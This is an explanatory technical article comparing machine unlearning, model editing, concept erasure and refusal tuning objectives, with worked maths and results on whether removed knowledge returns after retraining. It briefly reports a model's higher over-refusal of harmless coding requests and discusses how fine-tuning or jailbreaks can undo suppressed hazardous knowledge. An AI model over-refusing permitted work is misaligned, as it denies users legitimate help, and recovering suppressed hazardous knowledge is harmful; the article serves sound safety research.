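# Shared weaknesses of methods that train a model to forget one thing and keep the rest

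## What is the forget-and-retain objective?

A forget-and-retain objective is a training goal with two parts. One part changes a trained AI model's behaviour on some target, and the other preserves its behaviour elsewhere. The target can be a body of knowledge, a single fact, a visual style or a kind of behaviour. Four lines of research with different names use objectives of this kind.

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it lacked certain data, knowledge or abilities. A developer might want a chatbot to lose the expert virology that could help someone make a biological weapon, but still be able to explain mitochondria to a student. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) separates hazardous from harmless knowledge in biology and computer security. It introduces WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that borders on the hazardous in biology,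 cybersecurity and chemistry, as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. After unlearning, a model should do badly on WMDP but keep its general science scores. The first version had 4,157 questions, and *ICCU* (2026) describes a version with 3,668.

Model editing means changing a few weights so that a model gives a new answer to a factual question. Its obvious use is to correct errors, but researchers test it with false statements that the model rated as unlikely before the edit. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) edited a model to say that the Space Needle is in Paris instead of Seattle. The edited model should give the new location however the question is worded, and it should still place Seattle's other landmarks in Seattle. Their benchmark, CounterFact, contains 21,919 false facts of this kind, with reworded prompts to test the first requirement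 and prompts about neighbouring subjects to test the second.

Concept erasure, as used here, stops an image generator from producing a chosen object, style or person. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) erased Van Gogh's style from the image generator Stable Diffusion. They wanted to remove his style without changing the subject of the picture or affecting images in other painters' styles.

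Refusal tuning trains a model to decline harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes a common set-up, in which the training data mixes ordinary instructions with harmful prompts that are each paired with a refusal. The harmless requests that most need protection are those that resemble harmful ones. For example, database programmers routinely "drop" tables and "execute" commands, and *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) lists both words among those that can set off a refusal. Anthropic reported that, on coding tests related to cybersecurity, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also had a higher rate of over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

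### Weights, losses and gradients

A neural network is a calculation that turns an input into an output, and its weights are the adjustable numbers in that calculation. Activations are the intermediate results, which differ from prompt to prompt. The weights stay the same unless someone trains the model further.

The loss is a score used in training to measure how wrong the model is. A language model's loss is low when the model gave a high probability to the words that actually came next. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. A small step against the gradient therefore lowers the loss, and a small step along it raises the loss. Fine-tuning repeats such steps on a model after its main training, usually with far less data.

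Most of the language models discussed below are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token. In every layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens to these numbers, and the feed-forward part then adds the result of processing each token separately. Meng and colleagues found evidence that feed-forward parts in the middle layers play a large part in recalling a fact about a subject.

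Text-to-image diffusion models start from random noise and remove it gradually over many steps. At each step, a network predicts the noise to remove, and the prompt enters the network through cross-attention layers. Which weights a developer tunes visibly affects the pictures. When Gandikota and colleagues tuned only the cross-attention weights, Van Gogh's style disappeared from pictures whose prompt named him, and other painters' styles hardly changed. When they tuned the remaining weights, traces of his style also disappeared from pictures in other artists' styles.

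### The two terms

Developers supply two collections of examples. The forget set holds examples on which behaviour should change, and the retain set holds examples on which it should stay the same. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, write the general objective as a sum:

loss = forget term + α × retain term

The developer picks α, a number that is zero or larger. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) uses the same sum with a different Greek letter, and describes the leading methods as variations on the forget loss and on the balance between the two terms. Patel and Qiu (2025) use the same form beyond language models, for image classifiers and image generators, in *Learning to Unlearn while Retaining*.

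The simplest forget term is the ordinary loss on the forget set with a minus sign in front:

loss = −(loss on the forget set) + α × (loss on the retain set)

Lowering this sum is meant to make the model worse on the forget set and keep it good on the retain set. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests this with α = 1 as one of four baseline methods. The TOFU benchmark has 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors; researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then try to make it forget some. Many forget terms need no minus sign. In refusal tuning, for instance, the developer lowers the loss on a refusal.

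The number α sets how heavily the objective penalises damage to the retain set. At α = 0, nothing in the objective protects other behaviour. One of Meng and colleagues' comparison methods gives an idea of the result. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights, on a new fact alone, with no term to protect anything else. The new answer became more probable than the old one every time. It was also more probable than the correct answer on nearly 90% of the prompts about neighbouring subjects, up from 17% before the edit. A high α guards against this damage but can stop the model from forgetting.

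The objective subtracts the loss on the forget set, which has no upper limit, so the objective can keep improving as the model gets worse on that set, well past the point where the model no longer knows the material. In Maini and colleagues' experiments, models began to produce gibberish after as few as two passes through the forget set, even with methods that had access to retain data.

### One gradient step

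A model with two weights is enough to show what the objective does. Suppose the forget loss has gradient (3, 1) and the retain loss has gradient (1, 2). The gradient of the combined loss is then −(3, 1) + α(1, 2). Training moves against it, so a step of size η changes the weights by

η × [(3, 1) − α(1, 2)]

A small step changes any loss by roughly the dot product of that loss's gradient and the step, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. At α = 1 the step is η(2, −1), so the forget loss changes by η(3×2 − 1×1) = 5η and the retain loss by η(1×2 − 2×1) = 0. A different α would change both amounts.

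| α | Step | Change in forget loss | Change in retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | η(3, 1) | +10η | +5η |
| 0.5 | η(2.5, 0) | +7.5η | +2.5η |
| 1 | η(2, −1) | +5η | 0 |
| 2 | η(1, −3) | 0 | −5η |

At α = 0.5 the model forgets faster but performs worse on the retain set. At α = 2 it stops forgetting, and the step only improves its performance on the retain set, which was meant to stay the same.

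The reason is easier to see with the gradients as symbols. Write g_f for the forget gradient and g_r for the retain gradient:

change in forget loss ≈ η(|g_f|² − α g_f·g_r)

change in retain loss ≈ η(g_f·g_r − α|g_r|²)

The dot product g_f·g_r appears in both lines. When it is positive, it slows the forgetting in one and raises the retain loss in the other. Here it equals 3×1 + 1×2 = 5. If the retain gradient were (−1, 3), at right angles to (3, 1), the dot product would be zero. The forget loss would then rise by 10η whatever α is, and the retain loss would not rise.

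Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, use this same dot product to measure how hard an unlearning task is. They fix the length of the step and the amount by which the forget loss must rise, then derive the least damage that any such step can do to the retain set. For gradients of given lengths, that minimum damage never shrinks as the dot product grows. By their formula, the forget loss in the two-weight model can rise by about 2.2 per unit of step length without raising the retain loss. Any larger rise damages the retain set, and no permitted step can produce a rise above about 3.2 per unit. When the forget set and the retain set are identical, forgetting without damage is impossible.

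Papers use different signs for the same conflict between forgetting and retaining, which causes some confusion. Chen and colleagues take the gradients of the two plain losses, so a positive dot product means conflict. Patel and Qiu take the gradient of the forget term in the form that training minimises, so a negative value means conflict.

Forget and retain gradients are seldom perpendicular in real models, but a developer can adjust the step to compensate. Zhou and colleagues proved that a small step leaves the retain loss unchanged, to first approximation, if and only if the step is perpendicular to the gradients of the retain examples. Subtracting from the forget gradient (3, 1) its component along the retain gradient (1, 2) leaves (2, −1), which happens to be the α = 1 step in the table. This step produces half as much forgetting as the full forget gradient, 5η instead of 10η.

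The guarantee covers only a single small step, after which both gradients have changed, and only the examples in the retain set. It does not protect knowledge outside that set. Results from TOFU hint at where the damage to unprotected knowledge is greatest. As a model unlearned 5% of the fictitious authors, its answers about the others deteriorated sharply, its answers about real authors less so, and its general knowledge hardly at all. Maini and colleagues did not measure gradients in that experiment, but this order is what one would expect if the gradients of similar material overlap most.

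### Suppression, removal and the oracle model

So far this section has covered only the model's outputs, measured by which losses go up and which go down. But a model can fail to produce an answer either because the target is suppressed, meaning it is still in the weights but something blocks its use, or because the target has been removed, leaving nothing to recover.

Some developers have promised that their methods remove knowledge from a model. Li and colleagues argued that an unlearned model would be safer even after a successful jailbreak (a prompt that gets around its safeguards), because it would no longer contain the hazardous knowledge. Gandikota and colleagues presented their method as safe even for models whose weights are public. If the methods only suppress the knowledge, neither promise holds against someone who can train the model further.

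Ordinary tests cannot show whether a model has forgotten the target, because most of them count failures to answer. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, point out that a model which refuses every question about the target can get a near-perfect forgetting score on such a test, yet may behave nothing like a model that never saw the data. They would reserve the word "unlearning" for methods judged against a model trained without that data.

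That comparison model, called the oracle model, is trained from scratch without the target data. It is the field's closest approximation to real removal, but it can often do more than people expect. For example, a model trained without one person's cat photographs still recognises cats. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish undoing the effect of particular examples from removing the whole concept behind them, two aims that usually share a name. For the second aim, the oracle must be trained without any examples of the concept, including any that the developer failed to put in the forget set.

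An oracle is also a check on forgetting too much, because a model that does worse than the oracle on the forget set has forgotten more than it should. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) measured the distance between the outputs of unlearned models and those of a retrained reference model on TOFU. The distance was 0.7 to 1.2 for two methods that push down the probability of the forgotten answers, and about 0.1 for methods that try to restore the model's earlier behaviour.

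Even a perfect match with the oracle's outputs would not prove removal. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on English and Korean text and an oracle on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs on both languages until the difference was close to zero. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model appeared to have lost Korean, but when they trained both models on Korean text, it learned the language much faster than the oracle did. The two models' weights still differed even though their outputs nearly matched. The experiment used small models built for the purpose, which made a true oracle possible.

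Developers have no oracle for most of the cases that worry them. TOFU has a good substitute because its authors are fictional. No model can have seen them in pretraining, so a model fine-tuned without the forgotten authors can stand in for the oracle. WMDP has no such substitute, because its target is an area of knowledge scattered through the original training data. The idea fits model editing poorly, because the developer wants to replace the old answer with a new one. In refusal tuning, a developer may be content for the knowledge to remain as long as the model refuses to use it. Suppression is then intended, and the question is how well it holds.

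### The three suspected weaknesses

The four methods are similar, so they may fail in similar ways. They may suppress the target but leave it in the weights. A little further training may then bring it back, possibly even benign fine-tuning, which is training on data not meant to restore it. The change may also be too narrow and too broad at once, causing both leakage, where the target still appears for some inputs the change should have covered, and collateral damage, the loss of related knowledge or behaviour that the developer wanted to keep.

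The most telling evidence of suppression is held-out recovery. Researchers retrain the model on part of the target, and it also recovers parts that were not in the retraining data, faster than an oracle learns them. Showing fragility requires that the same further training restore the target in the changed model but not produce it in a comparable model that never had it. A badly drawn boundary would show up as both leakage and damage in the same model, with the worst damage to material that most resembles the target.

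Matching results from all four fields would show that the methods share a weakness, but not that the two-part objective causes it. Fine-tuning without a retain term might be just as easy to undo. The cause would then be fine-tuning in general, or starting from weights that already contain the target. Separating these explanations requires varying the objective while holding the starting weights fixed, then varying the starting weights while holding the objective fixed. An easier test is to check whether a fix for one method works for the other three, as it should if they share a cause.

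## Do the four methods optimise the same thing?

The four methods only partly optimise the same thing. Most of the methods add a forget term to a retain term, and one editing method solves practically the same equation as one erasure method. But some methods have no retain term, one treats the edit as a condition that must hold exactly, and they differ in what they replace the target with.

### Unlearning and refusal tuning

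Gradient difference, which Maini and colleagues tested on TOFU, is the simplest of the objectives. It is the loss on the retain set minus the loss on the forget set, and the negated forget loss has no lower bound. Lee and colleagues also tried a forget term with a lower bound of zero, which measures how far the model's predictions on the forget set are from rating every possible next token as equally likely.

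Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found another way to supply a floor. They began with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers so that it favours the better one in each pair. A forget set holds only unwanted answers, so they deleted the preferred answer from the formula. Let r be the probability of an unwanted answer under the model in training, divided by its probability under the original model. The forget term of negative preference optimisation (NPO) is the average over the forget set of

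(2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive number that the developer picks. Since r cannot fall below zero, neither can this term. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent one multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). With β = 1, that factor starts at 1 and falls to 0.2 once an answer is nine times less probable than it was, so answers that the model has mostly stopped giving hardly move the weights any more. As β approaches zero the factor stays at 1, and NPO turns into plain gradient ascent.

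NPO's formula has no retain term. Zhang and colleagues tested it alone and with the ordinary loss on the retain set added. The combination gave the first reasonable results for forgetting half of TOFU's fictional authors. Earlier methods struggled to forget even a tenth.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced together with WMDP, works on activations instead of answers. The developer chooses a layer and a random direction u, which then stays fixed. Write h for the activations of the tuned model at that layer and h₀ for those of the original model. The double bars below, when squared, stand for the sum of the squared entries:

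loss = ‖h(forget text) − c·u‖² + α‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖²

The number c sets how far along u the activations should go. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a variant in which c depends on how large the original activations were. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) notes that the retain text consists of general examples. RMU never specifies an answer, right or wrong. The model fails on the target because its later layers receive activations that are largely unrelated to the text.

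Supervised refusal tuning has the plainest objective of all, since both of its terms are ordinary losses:

loss = (loss on refusals to harmful prompts) + α × (loss on helpful answers to harmless prompts)

Developers may set α implicitly, through the mix of training examples. If they train on the average loss over both kinds of example, using nine harmless examples for every harmful one has the same effect as setting α = 9.

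Zhang and colleagues list the same pair of terms among existing unlearning losses, except that the model learns to answer "I don't know" where refusal tuning would teach it to decline. Formally, then, refusal tuning and this kind of unlearning are the same method applied to different prompts. The loss does not include the unwanted answer. That answer's probability falls only because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, and the refusal now takes most of the total. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) describes a DPO version that does include the unwanted answer, as the worse answer in each pair.

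Circuit breaking, which Zou and colleagues proposed in 2024, looks much more like RMU. Its technique, representation rerouting, compares the tuned model's activations with the original model's on the same text:

loss = a × max(0, cosine of h(harmful text) and h₀(harmful text)) + b × ‖h(harmless text) − h₀(harmless text)‖

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so circuit breaking's forget term reaches zero once the activations on harmful text are at right angles to their original direction. Its retain term is the same distance that RMU uses, but not squared. RMU moves the activations to a chosen point, while circuit breaking only moves them away from their old direction. Neither forget term directly trains the model to refuse.

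### Model editing

Editing methods treat a matrix W in the feed-forward part of a transformer layer as a lookup table. The input, or key k, encodes a subject such as the Space Needle, and the output, or value Wk, encodes the information retrieved about that subject.

Rank-one model editing (ROME) is the method with which Meng and colleagues moved the Space Needle to Paris. It looks for a new matrix Ŵ:

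minimise ‖ŴK − V‖ subject to Ŵk\* = v\*

K and V hold the keys and values to preserve, k\* is the key of the edited subject and v\* is its new value. The retain part is a quantity to minimise, but the edit is a constraint, so no amount of damage elsewhere can make the solution fall short of it. *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* (2024) labels the two parts "preservation" and "memorization". No gradient steps are necessary, because algebra gives the answer directly:

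Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*), where C = KKᵀ

The first bracket is the old matrix's error on the new fact. The factor C⁻¹ turns the change away from directions that the preserved keys use heavily. Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

The usual trade-off occurs one step earlier, in the search for v\*. Gradient descent adjusts v\* to make "Paris" probable, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a". But this search changes only v\*, and the weights stay fixed until the constrained step.

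ROME inserts one fact at a time. To insert thousands together, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, replaced the constraint with a second sum of squares. Their method, MEMIT, solves

minimise Σ‖Ŵk − m‖² over old associations + Σ‖Ŵk − m‖² over new associations

where m is the value that belongs with key k. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies this relaxation as the major difference between the two objectives. Nobody has a list of the old associations, so MEMIT substitutes an average over sampled keys, multiplied by a number λ that sets how heavily old associations count (typically 15,000). It also spreads the change over several layers, six of them in GPT-J.

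The effect of the relaxation is visible in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), which edited facts one after another in the same model. ROME's edits all succeeded until the model broke down. Some of MEMIT's edits failed along the way, but they disturbed neighbouring facts less. ROME's exactness helps little, however, when there are many edits. When Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 true facts into GPT-J, the model gave 96.7% of the new answers after MEMIT and 21.0% after ROME applied in sequence. Accuracy on unrelated facts was 27.0% before editing, 26.6% after MEMIT and 0.9% after ROME.

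AlphaEdit protects old associations by yet another route. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, dropped the retain term and restricted the change Δ with a projection matrix P:

minimise ‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖²

K₁ and V₁ hold the new keys and values, and the second term only keeps the change small. P confines the change to the null space of the preserved keys, the directions perpendicular to all of them, so every preserved output stays the same. This is the matrix version of a gradient step perpendicular to the retain gradients.

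The proof assumes an exact null space, but real keys rarely have one. Fang and colleagues therefore treat a direction as free if the preserved keys barely use it (an eigenvalue of K₀K₀ᵀ of at most 0.01, where K₀ holds the preserved keys), and they take those keys from a sample of 100,000 facts. After 2,000 sequential edits to Llama 3, AlphaEdit's success rate on new facts was 98.9%, against 65.7% for MEMIT. On prompts about neighbouring subjects, the model edited with AlphaEdit gave the correct answer the higher probability 67.9% of the time, compared with 51.6% for MEMIT and 89.5% for the unedited model. So the guarantee for sampled keys does not extend to everything a developer would want to keep.

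### Concept erasure

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method that removed Van Gogh's style, uses a frozen copy of the image generator as its teacher. The frozen copy predicts the noise in a half-finished picture twice, once with the concept in the prompt and once with no prompt. The difference between the predictions is what the concept contributes. ESD trains the other copy towards

target = (prediction without prompt) − η × (prediction with concept − prediction without prompt)

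and its loss, as *FlowErase-RL* (2026) writes it out, is the squared distance between the tuned model's prediction for the concept and this target. Suppose that naming Van Gogh raises one predicted number from 2 to 3. With η = 1, the target for that number is 1, as far below the neutral value as the old prediction was above it.

ESD, as Gandikota and colleagues first published it, has no retain term and uses no retain set. It limits damage only through the choice of which weights to tune. *CRCE* (2025) criticises ESD for ignoring every concept except the target, whether related or unrelated. Two later methods built on ESD, AdvUnlearn and Receler, add a penalty for departing from the original model on a retain set, according to *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025). In October 2026, *Haste Makes Waste?* still called ESD's loss the main erasure term in many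 methods that use fine-tuning.

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) does have both terms. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, change the matrices that carry the prompt into cross-attention:

minimise Σ‖Wc − v\*‖² over erased concepts + Σ‖Wc − W₀c‖² over preserved concepts

Here c is the list of numbers that encodes a concept's name, and W₀ is the old matrix. To erase an artist, the developer sets v\* to the old matrix's output for a more general word, such as "art". The solution takes less than a minute to compute. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) still used UCE as a baseline, partly because UCE needs no retraining.

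The list of preserved concepts can be empty. UCE inverts a matrix that has no inverse when the list is short, so the method adds a preservation term for every coordinate direction. *Empty SPACE* (2026) presents this as a third term in the objective, which also helps with preservation. Gandikota and colleagues listed nothing to preserve when they erased objects such as the French horn, so this general term was the only one preserving other concepts.

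### MEMIT and UCE solve nearly the same equation

Treat UCE's encoded names as keys, and its objective matches MEMIT's term by term. Gandikota and colleagues derive MEMIT's update from their own objective in an appendix. The derivation is short. Let K₀ and M₀ hold the preserved keys and values, K₁ and M₁ the new ones, and write C₀ for K₀K₀ᵀ. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to the new matrix is zero:

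Ŵ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = M₀K₀ᵀ + M₁K₁ᵀ

The old matrix already fits the preserved pairs as well as any matrix can, so W₀C₀ = M₀K₀ᵀ. Substituting this and solving for the change Δ = Ŵ − W₀ gives

Δ = (M₁ − W₀K₁)K₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

In UCE, the old matrix fits the preserved pairs by definition, because the preserved values are its own outputs. MEMIT instead assumes that pretraining produced this fit. To fill in the equation, MEMIT samples its preserved keys and finds each new value by gradient descent, whereas UCE takes its preserved concepts from a list and computes each new value from another concept. MEMIT uses a λ in the thousands, but *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) ran UCE with weights of 1 for both erasing and preserving.

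A matrix with a single weight w shows the compromise that both methods make. The old weight is 1, so the output equals the input. Input 1 should now give 0, and input 0.5 should still give 0.5, with a penalty of 4 on errors there. The loss is

(w − 0)² + 4(0.5w − 0.5)² = w² + (w − 1)²

which is smallest at w = 0.5. The formula for Δ agrees: (0 − 1) × 1 / (4 × 0.25 + 1) = −0.5. Input 1 now gives 0.5, so the edit has got halfway, and the output that was meant to stay at 0.5 has dropped to 0.25. A penalty of 36 would put the weight at 0.9, which protects the second output at the price of nearly abandoning the edit.

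ROME and AlphaEdit go to opposite extremes on the same problem:

| Method | New weight | Output for input 1 (should be 0) | Output for input 0.5 (should be 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT or UCE, penalty 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| ROME | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

ROME must satisfy its constraint, so it does not preserve the other output at all. AlphaEdit cannot change the weights, because the preserved input lies along the only available direction.

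If the forget term in gradient difference is minus the squared error on the old answer, the loss becomes (α/4 − 1)(w − 1)². With α above 4, the best weight is 1 and nothing changes. With α below 4, the loss falls without limit as w moves away from 1 in either direction. There is no halfway point to settle at, because the forget term penalises the old answer without setting a target to replace it.

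A model with one weight is the worst case, because the outputs for both inputs depend on that weight. With two weights, both starting at 1, changing them to (0, 1) makes the output for the input (1, 0) exactly 0 and keeps the output for (0, 1) at exactly 1. Real models fall between these two cases. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) proves a related trade-off for concepts that overlap inside an image generator.

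### Where the likeness breaks down

The methods differ more in how they preserve the model's other behaviour than in how they forget. Gradient difference, RMU, circuit breaking, MEMIT and UCE minimise a retain term, while AlphaEdit restricts the change. In ESD, retention depends on which layers the developer leaves unchanged. ESD has only one loss, so if it fails in the same way as the others, a conflict between forget and retain losses cannot be the whole explanation for the shared weaknesses.

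Model editing supplies a new answer, and methods in the other fields often do too. UCE replaces the artist with "art", refusal tuning supplies a refusal, and RMU supplies a random vector. Gradient difference, NPO and circuit breaking supply no replacement. ESD has a definite target, but nobody would recognise it as a replacement. So the same field can contain both methods that overwrite the old behaviour and methods that only push the model away from it.

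Some methods combine the two. In *ZeroUnlearn*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) treat unlearning as an edit, using an objective with three named terms. The "forget term" maps sensitive inputs to a neutral value, such as the one for an end-of-text marker, and the "utility term" preserves the outputs for sampled general knowledge. Together these are MEMIT's objective. The "zero term" pushes the new output to be at right angles to the old one, much as circuit breaking does with activations. They added this term because conventional editing only gave them a new mapping from input to output, and they wanted more than that.

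The methods differ more deeply in purpose. Refusal tuning targets a behaviour and can leave the knowledge in place, whereas NPO is meant to produce a model that behaves as if it had never seen the forget set. The formula doesn't show which purpose a method has, because training on "I don't know" answers is used for both.

### An exact guarantee, against linear classifiers

None of these objectives guarantees that the target is gone. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose and colleagues proposed in 2023, does have an exact but narrow guarantee of removal. It removes a labelled property, such as the gender of the person a text describes, from a model's activations. Despite its name, it is unrelated to concept erasure in image generators.

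LEACE makes the smallest change to the activations, measured by mean squared distance, that gives them zero covariance with the label. Like ROME, it imposes an exact constraint for forgetting and minimises a quantity for retention. When the covariance is zero, the average activation is the same whether or not the property is present. Belrose and colleagues proved that no linear classifier can then achieve a lower average loss than one that ignores the activations, for any of the usual convex losses.

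A nonlinear classifier may still detect a property that LEACE has erased. Suppose an activation is always 0 when the property is absent, and is 1 or −1 equally often when it is present. Its average is 0 in both cases, so logistic regression (a standard linear classifier) learns nothing from it, but its square is 1 only when the property is present. The later layers of a transformer are also nonlinear, so they could in principle use this information. LEACE's guarantee also covers only the data used to compute the covariance. Still, the guarantee defines precisely what LEACE rules out, while the losses for unlearning and refusal provide no such definition.

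### Should all of this be called unlearning?

Yoon and colleagues argue that "unlearning" should refer only to removing a precisely specified set of training data. They classify other methods by their effects. Gradient ascent and NPO suppress the likelihood of certain outputs, RMU and circuit breaking obfuscate internal representations, and editing overwrites associations. Training a model to answer "I don't know" is refusal, which they regard as a form of alignment.

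One reason is that many requests to forget have no definite boundary. A request to forget Stephen King might cover his life, his novels, quotations from them or discussions of the films. Someone has to decide what it covers, and that decision sets a policy on what the model may say rather than identifying a set of data. Their other argument is about skills. Suppose a developer trains a model on mathematical solutions without permission and must then unlearn them. Even if the model refuses those problems, the data may have made it better at mathematics in general. By their definition, the model may keep that improvement only if a model retrained without the solutions would have it too.

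Triantafillou and colleagues also want stricter terms, but they define "unlearning" the opposite way. They call undoing the effect of specific examples "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour. Under their definition, removing hazardous knowledge from a model is a clear case of unlearning, whereas Yoon and colleagues describe what WMDP measures as capability suppression. Both groups propose the same test, a comparison with an oracle model.

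The case for grouping the methods together is practical. In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) treated unlearning as an edit whose new answer is "I don't know", and compared editing methods with unlearning baselines. On Llama 2 with seven billion weights, they tried to remove 40 real-world facts learned in pretraining and, separately, 20 items about synthetic contracts that they had added by fine-tuning. The scores are ROUGE-1 recall, roughly the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the model's answer. They should be low for the items to be forgotten and high for those to be retained.

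| Method | Pretrained facts: forgotten | Pretrained facts: retained | Contracts: forgotten | Contracts: retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| DPO with "I don't know" | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MEMIT | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.94 |

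AlphaEdit did best overall on the pretrained facts, and rewording the questions raised its forget score only from 0.08 to 0.14, compared with a rise from 0.30 to 0.42 for gradient difference. On the contracts, the two unlearning methods in the table did better than all the editing methods. ROME and MEMIT ruined the model in both tests.

Li and colleagues improved the poor results of ROME and MEMIT by merging five questions into one edit. This is possible only when editing is used for forgetting, because many questions can then share the answer "I don't know". They added the retain score to one minus the forget score, so 2 is perfect and a score near 1 means a useless or unchanged model. With 80 facts to forget, ROME with merged edits scored 1.622 and MEMIT 1.632, slightly ahead of gradient difference at 1.596.

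Editing methods can therefore compete at making a model stop answering. But the scores compare the model's words with the correct answer and don't use an oracle, so they cannot show whether this is unlearning in either of the stricter senses. For example, WISE keeps its edits in a side memory, so a good score is weak evidence that the original weights lost anything.

### The objectives compared

The last column gives what each method promises on paper, and "none" means that the developer has an aim but no proof.

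| Method | Forget term | Retain term | Weights changed | Intended guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | Loss on the forget set, with a minus sign | Loss on the retain set | Any the developer tunes | None; aims to imitate the oracle |
| NPO | Average of (2/β) log(1 + r^β) | None, unless the developer adds one | Any the developer tunes | Slower collapse than gradient ascent |
| RMU | Distance from a random vector | Distance from the original activations | At or before the chosen layer | None; aims to make the model fail on the target |
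| Supervised refusal tuning | Loss on refusals | Loss on helpful answers | Any the developer tunes | None; aims for refusals |
| Circuit breaking | Cosine with the original activations | Distance from the original activations | At or before the layers compared | None; aims to derail harmful output |
| ROME | Exact constraint | Squared error on sampled keys | One feed-forward matrix | The edited key gives exactly the new value |
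| MEMIT | Squared error on new associations | Squared error on old associations, from a sample | Several feed-forward matrices | Best compromise between the two sums |
| AlphaEdit | Squared error on new associations | None; a projection restricts the change | Several feed-forward matrices | Outputs for sampled keys stay the same, approximately |
| ESD | Distance from a prediction steered away from the concept | None | Cross-attention layers, or all the others | None; aims to stop the concept appearing |
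| UCE | Squared error on substitute outputs | Squared error on preserved concepts | Key and value matrices in cross-attention | Best compromise between the two sums |
| LEACE | Exact constraint: zero covariance with the label | Mean squared change in activations | None; it transforms activations | No linear classifier beats one that ignores the activations |

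## How much returns after training on part of the target?

A model has lost a fact only if its weights no longer depend on that fact. Deeb and Roger (2024) define removal this way in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* and build a test around the definition. Their example compares our world, where the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, with one where it was founded in 1949 and the training data gave that year. If unlearning has removed the date, the weights in the two worlds should not differ predictably.

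In symbols, let Y be the correct answer, θ the weights after ordinary training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Removal means

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Suppose 1948 and 1949 are equally likely beforehand. If someone with access to the weights can name the right year with probability p, the weights hold at least

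1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits about it. That comes to 0 for a coin flip, about 0.53 when p is 0.9, and 1 when the guess is always right. The bound works in one direction only. Successful guessing proves that information survived, but unsuccessful guessing may just mean that the guesser used a poor method.

The definition is meant for answers that nobody could work out from other knowledge. A model that has forgotten the WHO's founding year can still use other knowledge to rule out 1648.

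### Retraining on one part and testing the other

Deeb and Roger estimate the surviving information indirectly, because nobody can train a large model in two different worlds. They take a collection of facts that can't be guessed from one another and divide it at random into two parts, T and V. They apply the unlearning method to both parts, retrain the unlearned model on T, and measure its accuracy on V. The retraining never shows the model an answer from V, so any of those answers that come back were still in the weights. They could come back because unlearning may have taught the model to withhold such facts in general, and retraining on T undoes this for V as well.

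Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama 3 with eight billion weights, using gradient difference, RMU and a third method that trains the model on wrong answers. The facts learned in pretraining were dates of twentieth-century events and answers to questions from MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam in academic subjects) and WMDP. Because many WMDP questions overlap, they kept only 785 of the 3,260 on biology and cybersecurity. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so that the result would not depend on one format.

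Their measure is the recovery rate:

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining)

For facts from pretraining, at least 88% returned with every method. This figure includes only models that had lost no more than 5% of their original accuracy on the retain questions, since a method that ruins the model is useless.

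The recovery rate slightly overstates recovery because it counts lucky guesses. Suppose the original model scores 60% on questions with four options. A recovery rate of 88% then means a score of about 53%. But a model that had lost everything would still score 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 42%. If we count only the score above 25%, the model in this example has regained about four fifths of what the original knew.

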